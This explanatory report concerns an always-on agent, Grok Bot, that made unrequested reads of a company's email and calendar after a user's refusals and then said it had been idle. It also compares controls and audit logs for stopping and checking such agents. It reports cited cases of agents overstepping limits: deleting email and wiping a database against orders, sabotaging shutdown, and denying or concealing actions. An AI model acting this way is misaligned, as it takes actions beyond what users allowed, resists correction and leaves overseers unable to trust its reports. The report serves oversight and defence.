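Grok Bot uses more than one model. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reported on 7 October that the bot would also use a model from Anthropic, a rival of xAI. Elon Musk's stated principle was to use whatever was most likely to give the best outcome. According to Cursor's settings page, Grok Bot selects the model itself, so users have no menu for it. One model may therefore handle a conversation in the evening, while another handles a background turn in the morning. The second model may be cheaper, since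 nobody is waiting for the answer.

The surrounding software was also changing quickly. קאהאן reports in ynet that Profero, the company that found a way to break out of the bot's workspace, counted more than 240 version updates in the 75 days or so after 24 August. At about three a day, one or two updates could have come in the 15 hours between the bot's promise and its requests. It is therefore risky to infer the bot's behaviour that morning from its reply the evening before, and a test on today's Grok Bot may not reproduce what happened in October.

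A narrow reading is the easiest of the four explanations to test from outside. A tester can decline one bot's offer of a recurring check and explicitly forbid a second bot to open, search or list anything in a connected app. If only the first bot keeps sending requests, the wording explains the difference, but if both do, a narrow reading is at most a partial explanation.

### An instruction that did not reach the next turn

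A language model has access to an earlier conversation only if the platform includes some record of it in the current context. Grok Bot keeps preferences, facts and summaries but, according to Cursor, does not replay every earlier message, so the record may not include the exact wording of the user's refusals.

The refusals could have reached the morning turn as recent messages, as a saved preference or as part of a summary. The platform might include recent messages in turns the user starts but leave them out of background turns to save money. The model might not have saved a preference because the employee never asked it to remember one. A summary might have reduced the refusals to a note about recurring check-ins that didn't mention reading email.

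The last case combines a narrow reading with a lost instruction. In the evening, the model misinterpreted the refusals and saved that interpretation in a note. In the morning, the model received the note without the conversation that could have corrected it. Even a much better model could not have inferred what the employee wanted from the note alone.

In early September, Cursor's guide advised users to put lasting rules in a bot's description and use the chat for the current task. By 31 October, personal bots no longer had a description, and Cursor's documentation advised users to change a bot's behaviour through the chat. A description suits lasting rules because a platform can include it unchanged in every turn, whereas a chat message may be left out or altered when the platform selects and summarises earlier messages. Cursor advises users to back safety boundaries with approvals and Auto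 Review rules "rather than memory alone".

The refusals may also not have reached Auto Review. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, Auto Review is on by default, and users can change its decisions by adding custom rules in the settings. A refusal in the chat doesn't automatically become a custom rule. The requests arrived at NewCore's gateway, so if Auto Review was on, it let them through.

The bot's later statement that it had been idle suggests the same explanation. The background turns left no entry in the chat history, so a model that answered from that history would have had no record of them. If information about background turns doesn't reach the chat, information from the chat may not fully reach background turns. This is weak evidence, because a platform can easily share context one way and not the other.

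### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act without Yue's approval. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it kept going, so Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent to shut it down.

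Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent's software replaces a long context with a shorter summary to make room. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue reported that the agent lost the original instruction in the process.

The compaction explains the first deletions better than it explains what followed. Yue's orders to stop came after it, so it cannot have removed them. The software may have held the orders until the agent finished a series of actions, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This answer doesn't refute Yue's account, because the question repeated the instruction and put it back into the context.

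OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw v2026.2.9*, a post on what appears to be an unofficial site, describes a related fault. Compaction could also drop the scheduled triggers and system messages that had woken the agent, leaving it to start work without a record of why. An always-on agent in that state might well look through email and calendars for something to do. The post describes the fault as fixed in the February release. It doesn't mention Yue, and restoring triggers would not bring back a user's lost instruction.

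Yue's agent lost its instruction partway through a long job, when the size of the inbox forced compaction. In Grok Bot's case, a night passed between the refusals and the requests, and no one has reported that the employee's conversation was long enough to need compaction. If the refusals were lost, it more likely happened when the platform assembled a new context for the check-in. Yue's case therefore supports the idea that agents can lose a prohibition between steps, but it does not show that Grok Bot lost one in the same way.

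### An instruction the model disregarded

The most serious possibility is that the morning's model had a clear ban in its context and called the apps anyway. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported similar behaviour from Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent ran a command that wiped the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

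When Lemkin asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and had "panicked" on seeing empty query results. Lemkin reported soon afterwards that it had broken the freeze again. The repeat violation is better evidence of disregard than the confession, because the freeze had just been the main subject of the conversation.

An agent's confession is poor evidence of why it disobeyed. Yue's agent also admitted to violating a rule it remembered, although Yue concluded that it had lost the rule. A model given an accusation and a record of the damage can write a plausible admission whether or not the instruction was in its context when it acted. Denials are also poor evidence, so Grok Bot's claim to have been idle doesn't show that it was hiding anything.

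Replit's agent also differed in that it was working on a project Lemkin had given it, and the empty results looked like a fault to repair. Many failures of this kind begin when a model puts finishing a job ahead of a rule about how to do it. No one has reported that Grok Bot had an unfinished job, and the employee's refusals were probably less clear than a code freeze.

An experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, avoids some of these uncertainties because the instruction and the action were in the same short context. In May 2025 the group gave models a series of maths problems, warned them that the computer would shut down partway through, and explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. A model can therefore act against a plain instruction it has just received, though o3 usually complied and, like Replit's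 agent, had a task to finish.

The text that opens each check-in may have given Grok Bot a task. The platform has to supply some text, which could be anything from a bare time signal to an instruction to review the user's apps for anything urgent. Such an instruction would have come from the developer and conflicted with the user's earlier refusal. Developers generally train models to give developers' instructions more weight than users' when the two conflict, so the model would have been following its developer when it appeared to ignore its user.

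If that happened, xAI would be mostly responsible, because it wrote the order. It could easily fix the problem by adding a sentence to the check-in text instructing the model to end the turn if the user has asked it to stay out of their apps. The fix would work only if the user's refusals were in the same context as the check-in text.

### How well models keep to earlier instructions

Studies from 2025 and 2026 help estimate how likely a model is to drop an instruction that is still in its context. Philippe Laban, Hiroaki Hayashi, Yingbo Zhou and Jennifer Neville published one of the largest, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in May 2025. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function or a database query into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, performance averaged 39%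 lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into a single message. Performance stayed at about 95% of the original level, so most of the loss came from spreading the instruction over several turns. Across several turns, the models' best runs were only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs roughly doubled. The researchers found that the models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those assumptions even when later messages should have changed them.

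This is a plausible explanation of how the bot handled the four refusals. If it interpreted the conversation as being about routines at the first "no", it might have kept that interpretation through the other three, even if the employee's wording became broader. But the participants in the study's conversations were adding requirements to a task, not telling a model to leave something alone.

*MultiChallenge*, a benchmark that Scale AI published in January 2025, comes closer. In one of its four kinds of test, the user's first message gives an instruction that should hold for the whole conversation, and the final message tests whether the model still follows it. Conversations can last up to ten turns. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the tests across all four kinds. In August 2025 OpenAI reported 69.6% for GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since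 then, so a leading model in late 2026 would be unlikely to overlook a plain rule in a short chat.

Rauno Arike, Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues tested agents over long runs in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, then pressured them towards a competing goal. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the context grew, the agents became more likely to continue patterns in it.

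Achyutha Menon and colleagues followed this up in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Newer models mostly held to their goals under direct pressure, but they often drifted when they started with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters for an always-on bot, whose context may contain days of its own unrequested offers and checks and a single message telling it to stop. The model might continue the pattern despite that message. If the platform switches models, a stronger model could also continue the habits of the one before it.

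*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, a 2026 study by Magnus Saebo and colleagues, tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 on coding tasks with an explicit constraint in their instructions. The agents broke the constraint more readily when it conflicted with values such as security and privacy than when it supported them. An order to stay out of someone's email supports privacy, so this finding is slight evidence against the explanation that Grok Bot disregarded the order in the NewCore case. But the agents sometimes broke constraints that protected privacy when they were under sustained pressure.

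All these studies kept the instruction in the model's context, so they show how models misread or neglect instructions they have received. If a platform fails to pass an instruction on, the results can be worse than any of these studies found. If the morning turn contained a clear ban on reading, a recent model would probably have obeyed it on any one occasion, which makes it more likely that the instruction was unclear or missing.

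A bot that rarely ignores a ban can still be likely to breach it if it wakes often. Suppose a model respects a ban in 98% of check-ins and the platform wakes it every hour. If each check-in is independent, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%, in a day, and about 91% in five days. Occasional disregard could therefore explain a request the morning after a refusal, but not requests at most check-ins. Those would point to a misread or missing instruction, or to automatic fetching.

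### How to separate the explanations

Most likely, xAI's servers started the bot on schedule, and the model then had, at best, a record of the refusals that covered only recurring checks. This explanation fits NewCore's tracing, the narrow promise and Cursor's description of bot memory, and it doesn't assume that a capable model acted against a clear order. I don't rule out automatic fetching, which would explain the requests without any mistake by the model.

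A tester could use Cursor's duplication feature, available on an iPhone, to check whether a ban on reading affects a bot's requests. Cursor says the copy keeps the original's profile, settings, skills and routines but not its conversation history or learned memory. The tester could give a bot an explicit ban on reading, duplicate it, and route both bots' connected apps through a gateway for a week. If only the copy sends requests, the ban reached the original's background turns and worked. If both send requests at a similar rate, the ban made no difference, and the tester still has to find out whether the platform lost it, the model did not follow it, or the servers fetched the data themselves.

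A second test could separate those three explanations. The tester tells a bot to begin every turn by writing the time, and any rules it has about unprompted work, to a file on its cloud computer. If an entry quotes the full ban and a request appears in the gateway log seconds later, that would be strong evidence that the bot disregarded the ban. An entry that mentions only recurring check-ins would show that the ban had been narrowed when it was saved to memory. If requests appear with no entry at all, then probably either the bot lost the instruction to write the file along with the ban, or the servers sent the requests before the model ran. If the calls always came in the same order, the servers would be the more likely cause. The tester should run this without the duplicate bot, which could read the ban in the file because bots on one account share their files.

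xAI could settle the matter with much less work. If it kept the full input to the turn that produced the first request after the promise, that text would show whether the refusals were there, how the platform had worded them, and what the check-in told the model to do.

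## Which controls stop an always-on agent

NewCore reported its bots' behaviour to Grok Bot support on 4 November 2026. Support replied the next day that the bots were running automatic background checks, and that no user or administrator setting could turn these off. On 12 November a proactive messages setting appeared in Cursor's dashboard. It controls background check-ins and is on by default, so a team's bots keep running them until an administrator switches it off.

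Press accounts differ on whether xAI commented. Ubergizmo reports that it did not respond, while other coverage says xAI's position is that its documentation covers such activity and that bots ask before making changes. Neither point addresses NewCore's complaint, because xAI hadn't documented that check-ins access connected apps, and the two bots tried only to read data, not change it.

xAI added the setting within eight days, before NewCore went public. According to support's reply, the employee had no setting in late October that would stop check-ins from starting, and could only limit what a check-in could reach. Anyone who can't use the new setting is still in that position.

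### Nine controls compared

The table lists the controls roughly from weakest to strongest. Those near the top depend on a model following an instruction or on the user being there to respond, while those near the bottom work whatever the model does. The entries reflect what xAI and Cursor documented between 31 October and 23 November 2026.

| Control | What it stops | Who can set it | How long it lasts | What it leaves running |
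|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Whatever the model agrees to and still has in its context | The user | Until the platform drops or shortens it | Check-ins, and possibly their read requests |
| "Stop now" | The work in progress | The user | Until the next turn | Check-ins and routines |
| Denying an approval card | The action on the card | The user | Until the user's next message | Any action that raises no card |
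| Pausing routines | Scheduled and event-driven runs | The user | Until the user resumes them | Check-ins |
| "Ask first" rule | Matching actions, unless the user approves | The user, or an Enterprise administrator for a team | Until someone removes the rule or turns off Auto Review | Check-ins, and possibly their read requests |
| Proactive messages setting | Check-ins | A team administrator | Until an administrator turns it back on | Routines, requested work and all existing access |
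| Disconnecting the app | Requests through that app's connector | The user, or an administrator who blocks it | Until someone reconnects it | Check-ins, and access through the website |
| Revoking authorisation | Requests that use the revoked credential | The account's owner, at the source service | Until the owner authorises it again | Check-ins, and separate website logins |
| Gateway | Requests that its rules or the owner don't approve | Usually a company | While the apps' traffic passes through it | Check-ins, and access through the browser |

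Only the proactive messages setting stops check-ins from starting. The other controls affect either a turn that is already running or what that turn can access.

### Messages, "Stop now" and denials

A message in the chat takes almost no effort and may keep the model out of the user's apps, provided the platform passes it on to the next background turn, but it can't stop the timer. Administrators can give a more durable instruction through Team Rules. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, updated on 12 November, describes these as instructions that every member's bots follow and no member can switch off. A team rule against unrequested reading would probably remain in effect overnight more reliably than a chat message, but it is still an instruction to a model. xAI recommends Auto Review rules, not Team Rules, for deciding what needs approval.

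A "Stop now" message is for work the user can see. According to Cursor's guide, which dates from no later than 31 October, a direct message takes priority over background work and can redirect the current turn. In principle the user could therefore interrupt a check-in, but they would have to know it was under way, and check-ins leave nothing in the chat. The message also doesn't undo completed actions, such as a search of the mailbox.

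An Enterprise administrator can take the stronger step of terminating a member's cloud computer. xAI's *Grok Bot security*, updated on 23 November, describes this as a way to end current work. Termination does not erase the disk or change the member's access, and the member's next session starts a fresh computer.

The approval cards that Auto Review shows in the chat look more promising, because they stop a particular action before it happens. According to xAI's help page *Approvals, security, and privacy*, once a user presses Deny, the bot won't try that action again, or ask about it, until the user sends another message. xAI revised the page on 23 November, six days after NewCore published, so the rules may have been different in October.

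That limit is easy to miss because the user's next message ends the protection even if it has nothing to do with the denied action. A user who refuses a mailbox search at nine and asks for a meeting summary at ten has ended it without meaning to. Permission lasts much longer, because "Always allow" saves a rule that lets similar actions run from then on, while Deny saves no rule. In the menu for custom rules, a user can choose "Allow automatically" or "Ask first" but can't forbid an action outright. xAI does offer "Never allow" for commands on the user's own laptop, so it could presumably offer the same for a mailbox.

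If the user doesn't answer an approval card from a routine or other background work, it expires after 30 minutes and the bot does not perform the action, whereas a card from a chat request waits indefinitely. NewCore's gateway also blocks an action if no one answers within three minutes. Expiry protects a sleeping user only if a card appears.

### Pausing routines

Pausing is the right control for scheduled work that has become a nuisance. On a desktop, the user clicks the bot's name at the top of the chat, opens the Details tab and right-clicks the routine. Pausing keeps the instructions and schedule for later, whereas deletion is permanent.

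Hiding a bot removes it from the sidebar, but Cursor warns that its routines continue. Deleting the bot removes its routines, profile and conversation. The user's other bots can still use the same connected apps because apps belong to the account rather than to individual bots.

Neither step would have solved the employee's problem, since check-ins continued even for users who deleted every routine. Pausing everything may even be worse for a user who values the bot, because it stops the scheduled work they chose and can inspect while the unscheduled work they can't see continues.

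### Does Auto Review cover background reading?

An "Ask first" rule would work well as a control if it applied to check-ins. The user describes an action in plain words, such as "read my email", under Settings > General > Custom rules. Grok Bot should then stop before any matching action and show a card asking for approval. xAI allows 20 rules of up to 1,000 characters each and saves them to the account, so they apply on every device.

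xAI does not document whether read requests from a check-in pass through Auto Review. The best evidence that they do is its statement that Auto Review checks "each action", including the use of a connected app, together with the 30-minute limit for cards from background work. A check-in is background work in any ordinary sense. But in its security guide of the same date, xAI describes Auto Review as evaluating "risky" actions, and a developer could easily decide that reading a calendar isn't one. Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, as it stood on 2 November, adds a condition. It lists app calls among the actions that Auto Review evaluates "with enforcement on", and enforcement is an Enterprise setting that is off by default.

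NewCore's log also doesn't show whether Auto Review was off, skipped the requests or let them through, since they would have reached the gateway in all three cases.

Auto Review should be well suited to this job because, according to xAI, it compares a bot's actions with what the member asked for. At a check-in the member has asked for nothing, so a strict reviewer would have no grounds for letting the bot open a mailbox, but a reviewer that looks mainly for damage would treat reading it as harmless. xAI could add a sentence to its help page explaining which kind of reviewer Auto Review is.

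Until it does, an "Ask first" rule is worth setting, but users shouldn't rely on it. Such a rule for reading email also applies when the user has asked for a summary, so each request requires an extra tap. A routine that prepares a briefing at 6:00 a.m. would stop at an approval card, and if the user didn't respond by 6:30, the card would expire and the briefing would leave out the email. Adding an "Allow automatically" rule for the briefing won't help, because "Ask first" takes precedence when both rules match. The user would have to write the exception into the "Ask first" rule, for example "read my email, unless I asked for it or a routine I set up is due". xAI doesn't explain whether the reviewing model can identify what started a turn, so the exception may not work as written.

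A custom rule can stop working without the user noticing, either because the Auto Review switch is off or because the user's team has shared its own set of rules, which replaces the user's.

### The proactive messages setting

The new setting is the only control that addresses the cause. With check-ins off, a background turn should start only when a message, a routine or another bot triggers it. Requested work continues as usual.

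It is less clear who can use the setting. Ubergizmo reports that team administrators can turn off proactive messages under bot capabilities in the Cursor dashboard. xAI's list of administrator controls, updated the day the setting appeared, includes switches for meetings and bot email under that heading but none for proactive messages. Only administrators can see the dashboard page with these switches. xAI's guide to personal settings, updated a day later, doesn't list a switch for proactive messages either. A person with an individual subscription therefore probably can't turn check-ins off, though the dashboard may have changed since. It is also unclear whether the setting comes with the cheaper Teams plan or only with Enterprise, where xAI puts many of its other controls.

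The name "Proactive messages" is unfortunate because it suggests that the switch controls whether a bot writes to people unprompted. An administrator could reasonably leave it on because the team likes the reminders, or turn it off and assume that the bot keeps reading. The bot's promise to stop suggesting check-ins can cause the same confusion.

A team that turns it off would mainly lose the unprompted help that SpaceXAI promised at launch, though routines can replace much of that help. A user who worries about unanswered email can schedule a search for it every weekday at four. Cursor also lets an event start a routine, and gives the example of a Slack message in an escalations channel that contains both a ticket link and the phrase "needs repro". With both kinds of routine, the user can see what the bot reads and when, and can pause the routine.

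Turning check-ins off means losing help with things nobody thought to schedule, such as a contract that expires next week and appears only in an old attachment. That help could occasionally be very valuable, but xAI does not appear to have published how often a check-in finds something useful, or how much private material a bot reads for each useful find. Without those figures, it is better to start with check-ins off and add routines for known needs. A team that misses the unscheduled help can turn check-ins back on.

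### Disconnecting the app and revoking its access

Removing access works no matter how the agent's turn began. According to xAI, as of 13 November, users can open Connect apps in the sidebar and select the count of connected apps next to the title to remove an app or turn off individual tools within it.

With the second option, a user might keep the tool that creates calendar events and turn off the one that searches mail. This is far less disruptive than disconnecting everything, and a model can't call a tool it doesn't have. It is also the closest thing an individual subscriber has to a ban on reading. It might not stop xAI's servers from fetching data automatically, if they do that, so the most sensitive accounts still need to be disconnected completely.

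Disconnecting email also stops the bot from finding messages on request and from reading the one-time codes that some websites send when it signs in.

A user can also revoke the bot's access by opening the security or connected-apps page of the source service, such as Google or GitHub, and withdrawing the authorisation granted at login. The authorisation may be listed under Cursor's name, because Cursor's servers hold the login tokens. After revocation, the service should reject the credential even if a copy remains on xAI's or Cursor's servers, whereas disconnecting inside Grok Bot relies on the bot's own platform to stop using it. xAI recommends both disconnecting and revoking.

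The bot can also reach the mail account through its website if a webmail session is still open on the cloud computer. Signing out closes that session, but the bot may be able to sign in again. xAI says a bot first tries a login saved in Vault (Grok Bot's password store) and then a connected password manager such as 1Password, so the user also needs to remove the login from both. For Slack and GitHub, the integrations that let an event start a routine are separate from the connected apps, so removing the app may leave the trigger in place.

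These controls don't erase what a bot has already saved. A user without a gateway should look through the files in the bot's workspace and ask the bot what it has stored in memory.

### Gateways and other company controls

A gateway is the strongest control for a company that wants its bots to keep working with email. Revoking access is a firmer control on any one account, but it blocks wanted requests as well as unwanted ones. A gateway can allow some requests and hold the rest, and it still works when xAI changes the bot's software.

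A gateway can interrupt work the user wants done. It receives a request without information about what started the turn, so it may hold a search the user asked for ten seconds earlier. A company can reduce these interruptions by letting low-risk requests through, or by holding requests only outside working hours, but then some check-ins will get through too. The gateway's supplier can also see the company's traffic, and the company has one more product to pay for and maintain.

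A company also needs to block connections that bypass the gateway. xAI lets administrators on every plan permit or block individual connectors. If the gateway works as a connector, an administrator can permit it and block the direct connections to Gmail or Slack. Blocking a connector doesn't block the service's website. Blocking the website requires Network Controls, an Enterprise feature that limits where the cloud computers can send traffic.

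If an administrator uses Network Controls to allow only certain websites, the restriction doesn't cover a bot's connected apps unless the administrator also turns on "Apply to MCP servers", which is off by default. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is the standard through which bots call apps.) xAI explains that bots reach these apps from Cursor's servers, not from the cloud computer. A list of blocked sites covers connected apps even when the switch is off, but xAI warns that such blocking is a best effort and not a security boundary.

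Inference hooks, an Enterprise feature in beta, could act earlier than any gateway. They send every request for model output to a security server the company chooses, and that server can refuse the request before the model runs. If the server can recognise a check-in from its text, it could end the turn before the bot requests anything. The company might also be able to see what the platform tells the model at a check-in, which a gateway can't show. Hooks start in a "Shadow mode" that records refusals without enforcing them, so an administrator must change the mode to block check-ins.

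### An order of steps for a single user

If a bot has already ignored a refusal, the user should revoke its access before working on its instructions. Revoking access takes a few minutes, works whether or not the model obeys, and is easy to reverse by logging in again.

1. If the bot is visibly working, send "Stop now".
2. Revoke its authorisation for the most sensitive account, usually email, at the source service. Then remove the app under Connect apps.
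3. Sign out of that service's website on the cloud computer, and delete its login from Vault and any connected password manager.
4. Send a lasting rule that forbids unrequested reading in so many words, and ask the bot what may still happen.
5. Look for the proactive messages setting in the Cursor dashboard. If it isn't there, ask support to turn off check-ins for the account.
6. Make sure that Auto Review is on, and add an "Ask first" rule for each app that stays connected.
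7. Replace any check-ins worth having with routines, and pause old routines that nobody needs.
8. Reconnect apps one at a time, with unneeded tools off, and leave email until last. Before reconnecting it, confirm that the unrequested activity has stopped.

A user who is only being cautious can start at step 4 and keep email disconnected until a task needs it. Step 2 will be disruptive for someone who relies on the bot to sort their mail every hour. They could keep the connection, but they should do so knowing that check-ins may read the mailbox too.

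### An order of steps for a team administrator

An administrator can start with the cause, because the proactive messages setting costs the team little and covers everyone at once.

1. Turn off proactive messages in the Cursor dashboard, and tell the team that routines will still run.
2. Block the connectors the team doesn't need. If bots have been making unrequested requests, block email and chat as well until a check shows that the setting works.
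3. Add a short team rule that bots may read connected apps only for a member's request or a routine.
4. On Enterprise, turn on enforcement of Auto Review before adding "Ask first" rules for the team, since the team's rules don't apply without it. Check that no group has an exemption.
5. On Enterprise, use Network Controls to close the website route to any service whose connector is blocked, and turn on "Apply to MCP servers" if using a list of permitted sites.
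6. Put a gateway in front of the apps that hold confidential material, if bots need to keep using them.

Administrators on the Teams plan have fewer options. As of 12 November, xAI gave every member of such a team access to Grok Bot by default, and administrators had no switch to turn it off. An older setting, Privacy Mode (Legacy), blocks Grok Bot completely, but it is an option only for teams that can select that mode and accept its effects on the rest of Cursor. For most of these teams, the strongest available control is to block connectors. Members should also sign out of the same services on their cloud computers, because the administrator can't stop Grok Bot from reaching those services through their websites.

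## How to check that the agent has stopped

Asking an agent whether it has stopped is the easiest check, but its answer can be wrong. The employee in NewCore's report asked the bot what it had done overnight from Thursday to Friday. The bot checked its records and answered that it had been idle, but NewCore's gateway had logged requests from it that night.

### A false answer, but probably not a lie

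NewCore doesn't interpret the bot's denial as concealment, because the calls were missing from the records the bot could see, including the chat history. Ubergizmo makes the denial sound like a cover-up by saying that the bot ignores commands to stop and then denies what it did.

On the usual philosophical definition, lying means saying something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. A night guard who reports a quiet night because the logbook is empty, unaware that a colleague forgot to fill it in, has said something false but hasn't lied. Philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. A more practical question is whether the model's context contained a record of its requests to the work accounts when it denied making them. If it did, the denial would look much more like a lie.

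Models do sometimes deny things that are in their context. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published experiments in which OpenAI's o1 worked against its developers' wishes and then answered questions about what it had done. The model kept up the deception in more than 85% of the follow-up questions, although the record of its actions was in its context. Only xAI can check what was in Grok Bot's context, so NewCore's reading is a judgment. It is still the better reading, because it fits the empty chat history and doesn't require the bot to have had a reason to hide anything.

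"I was idle" was still a bad answer, because the bot's incomplete record could not support it. "I have no record of any activity" would have been true, and it would have prompted the employee to look elsewhere. xAI could correct this by giving the bot a record of its background turns, or by instructing it to mention that its records may omit some of its activity.

Until then, a bot's report that it used an account is more useful than a report that it didn't. If the bot says it searched the mailbox at 2:10 a.m., the user can check the mailbox for activity at that time. If it reports nothing, the user has learned very little. SpaceXAI advises users to ask a bot for evidence, such as links, screenshots or a short action log. That works well for a finished task, because the user can open the link. But no link can show that a bot did nothing, and any action log it writes will have the same gaps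 as the records it draws on.

### Which records to trust

People often discover an agent's mistakes from something it produces. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a "CFO" agent to report monthly on his personal bank accounts. The agent was supposed to post only in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team", but it posted its first report in "Exec-team", a channel on the company's Slack. Mac found out because the head of product saw it there. Colleagues wouldn't see a read request, so someone has to look for a record of it.

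The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest on whether a bot is still trying to read an account.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's answer | The user | Anything missing from the bot's records, and anything the model gets wrong |
| Chat transcript | The user | Background check-ins |
| Platform activity log | xAI, and administrators if their plan includes one | Whatever xAI doesn't log or doesn't show |
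| Connected service's audit log | Usually administrators | Requests that never reached the service, and kinds of reading it doesn't log |
| Gateway log | Whoever runs the gateway | Requests that take another route, and the reason for a request |

Users can easily trust the transcript too much. According to SpaceXAI's help page, the transcript shows tool activity and computer use alongside ordinary messages, so a user who sees no tool activity overnight will naturally conclude that there was none. The times in the sidebar may also be misleading. In the example roster in SpaceXAI's design essay, most of the bots have a time or day beside their latest news, such as "Yesterday" or "Tuesday". A check-in that ends without a message would presumably leave that label unchanged.

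The transcript is more useful for explaining entries in other logs. If a gateway recorded a calendar request at 10:02 and the user had asked about a meeting at 10:01, the request needs no further investigation. The user has to look through every bot's own chat, because messages handing work from one bot to another appear there and not in a group chat. The search palette may cover only recent messages until the user chooses "Search older".

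A platform activity log could be the best record, because the platform can record whether a message, a routine or a timer started each turn. In August, eWeek noted that xAI offered audit capabilities to Grok's business customers, but that the launch materials for Grok Bot did not specify which of these controls applied to the beta. An administrator who now has an audit log should ask whether it includes check-ins and the data they request, because in many products an "audit log" is a list of sign-ins and changed settings, which would not show a bot reading email.

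An individual subscriber may find some evidence of continued activity in their usage figures. SpaceXAI counts every bot reply toward a user's allowance, including replies between bots. If it also counts check-ins, a rise in usage overnight, when no routine was scheduled, would suggest that something ran, but the figures wouldn't show what it read.

Of the last two rows in the table, the gateway log is better for finding out whether the bot tried to read something, and the service's audit log is better for finding out whether it succeeded. The 31 requests in NewCore's report expired at the gateway, so the email and calendar services never received them and would have logged nothing. But if a bot reads email through the browser on its cloud computer, the gateway has no record of it, while the mail service may show a sign-in from an unfamiliar machine.

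### What the connected services log

Google, Microsoft, Slack and GitHub all record when someone authorises an app, but they are much less consistent about recording what the app then reads. The fuller logs often require a more expensive plan.

Google Workspace has a log for OAuth, the standard that lets a user authorise an app without giving it a password. The log records when users grant and withdraw access. On some editions it also records each call an app makes, with the name of the operation. An administrator could see that an app had listed an employee's messages at 2:10 a.m., but not necessarily which messages. Employees can't open this log, and entries can take hours to appear.

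Microsoft 365 has an audit event for reading email, called MailItemsAccessed. In 2023, the State Department used an alert based on this event to discover that hackers linked to China had read the email of senior US officials. The department had paid for the log, and Microsoft later extended the event to customers on cheaper plans. If a mailbox generates more than 1,000 of these records in 24 hours, Microsoft stops recording the event for that mailbox for a day, so the log can miss some of a busy agent's activity. Calendar requests can appear in a separate log of calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Microsoft 365 data, but an administrator has to set that log up and needs a suitable licence.

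Slack offers its audit log to Enterprise customers. The log mostly covers administration and security, such as who signed in, who installed an app and who downloaded a file. It has not generally recorded when an app reads messages in a channel, so a company that wants to track this will probably need a gateway.

An organisation's owners can see its GitHub audit log, which mainly records changes. GitHub Enterprise Cloud also records when someone copies a repository or fetches updates from it, but keeps those entries for only seven days. To capture an app's other read requests, an enterprise has to turn on streaming of API requests to its own logging system. An individual's security log records events such as authorising an app, but not each file the app opens.

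A user with an ordinary Google or Microsoft account can see a list of the apps that have access, but not a full history of what each app read. The list is worth checking because an app that isn't on it should no longer be able to use an old authorisation. It doesn't show whether an app that is still listed has stopped making requests.

People in the European Union can also ask xAI for the data it holds about them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Finnish bank, that people are entitled to know when and why an organisation consulted their personal data. The same principle would probably cover a request about background check-ins. The company normally has a month to answer, so a request can help investigate a past episode but is not much help in monitoring a bot.

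### How long to watch

One unexplained request is enough to show that a bot hasn't stopped. A day without requests is harder to interpret, because an active bot may not have made any that day.

NewCore's totals can illustrate how long to wait. Two bots sent 31 requests in five days, an average of 3.1 per bot per day. If the requests were independent and arrived at a steady average rate, an active bot would have about a 4.5% chance of sending none in a day (e⁻³·¹, from the Poisson formula). On those assumptions, one day without requests would be fairly good evidence that a control had worked.

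But the requests were probably not independent, since one check-in can produce several. If each check-in produced five, the 31 requests would have come from about six check-ins, or 0.62 per bot per day. An active bot would then have a quiet day about 54% of the time, and it would take five quiet days in a row to bring the chance of missing an active bot back down to 4.5%.

| Requests per check-in | Check-ins per bot per day | Chance of a quiet day if the bot is still active | Quiet days needed to reach 4.5% |
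|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 46% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 54% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 73% | 10 |

With the total fixed, the number of days needed equals the number of requests per check-in. The press accounts don't give the time of each request, so we can't tell which row fits NewCore's bots. Anyone with a gateway log can find the row that fits their own bot by counting requests that arrive within a few minutes of each other as one check-in.

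The 4.5% is the chance that an active bot would stay quiet for that long, not the chance that the bot is still active, which also depends on how likely the control was to work. Suppose an administrator initially put the chance that the control had failed at 50%. If an active bot averages 0.62 check-ins per day, one quiet day would lower that chance to about 35%, and five quiet days to about 4%.

The calculation also assumes that the two bots were equally active, which they may not have been. If one sent 25 of the requests and the other six, again in groups of five, the less active bot would have checked in only 0.24 times a day. It would then have a 30% chance of sending no requests for five days even if it had not stopped, and an observer would need to wait 13 days for that chance to fall to 4.5%.

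How long the user needs to wait may depend on when the servers start the bot. If they start it at seven every morning, one morning without requests is strong evidence that it has stopped, but if they start it only after the user has been active, a weekend without requests is weak evidence.

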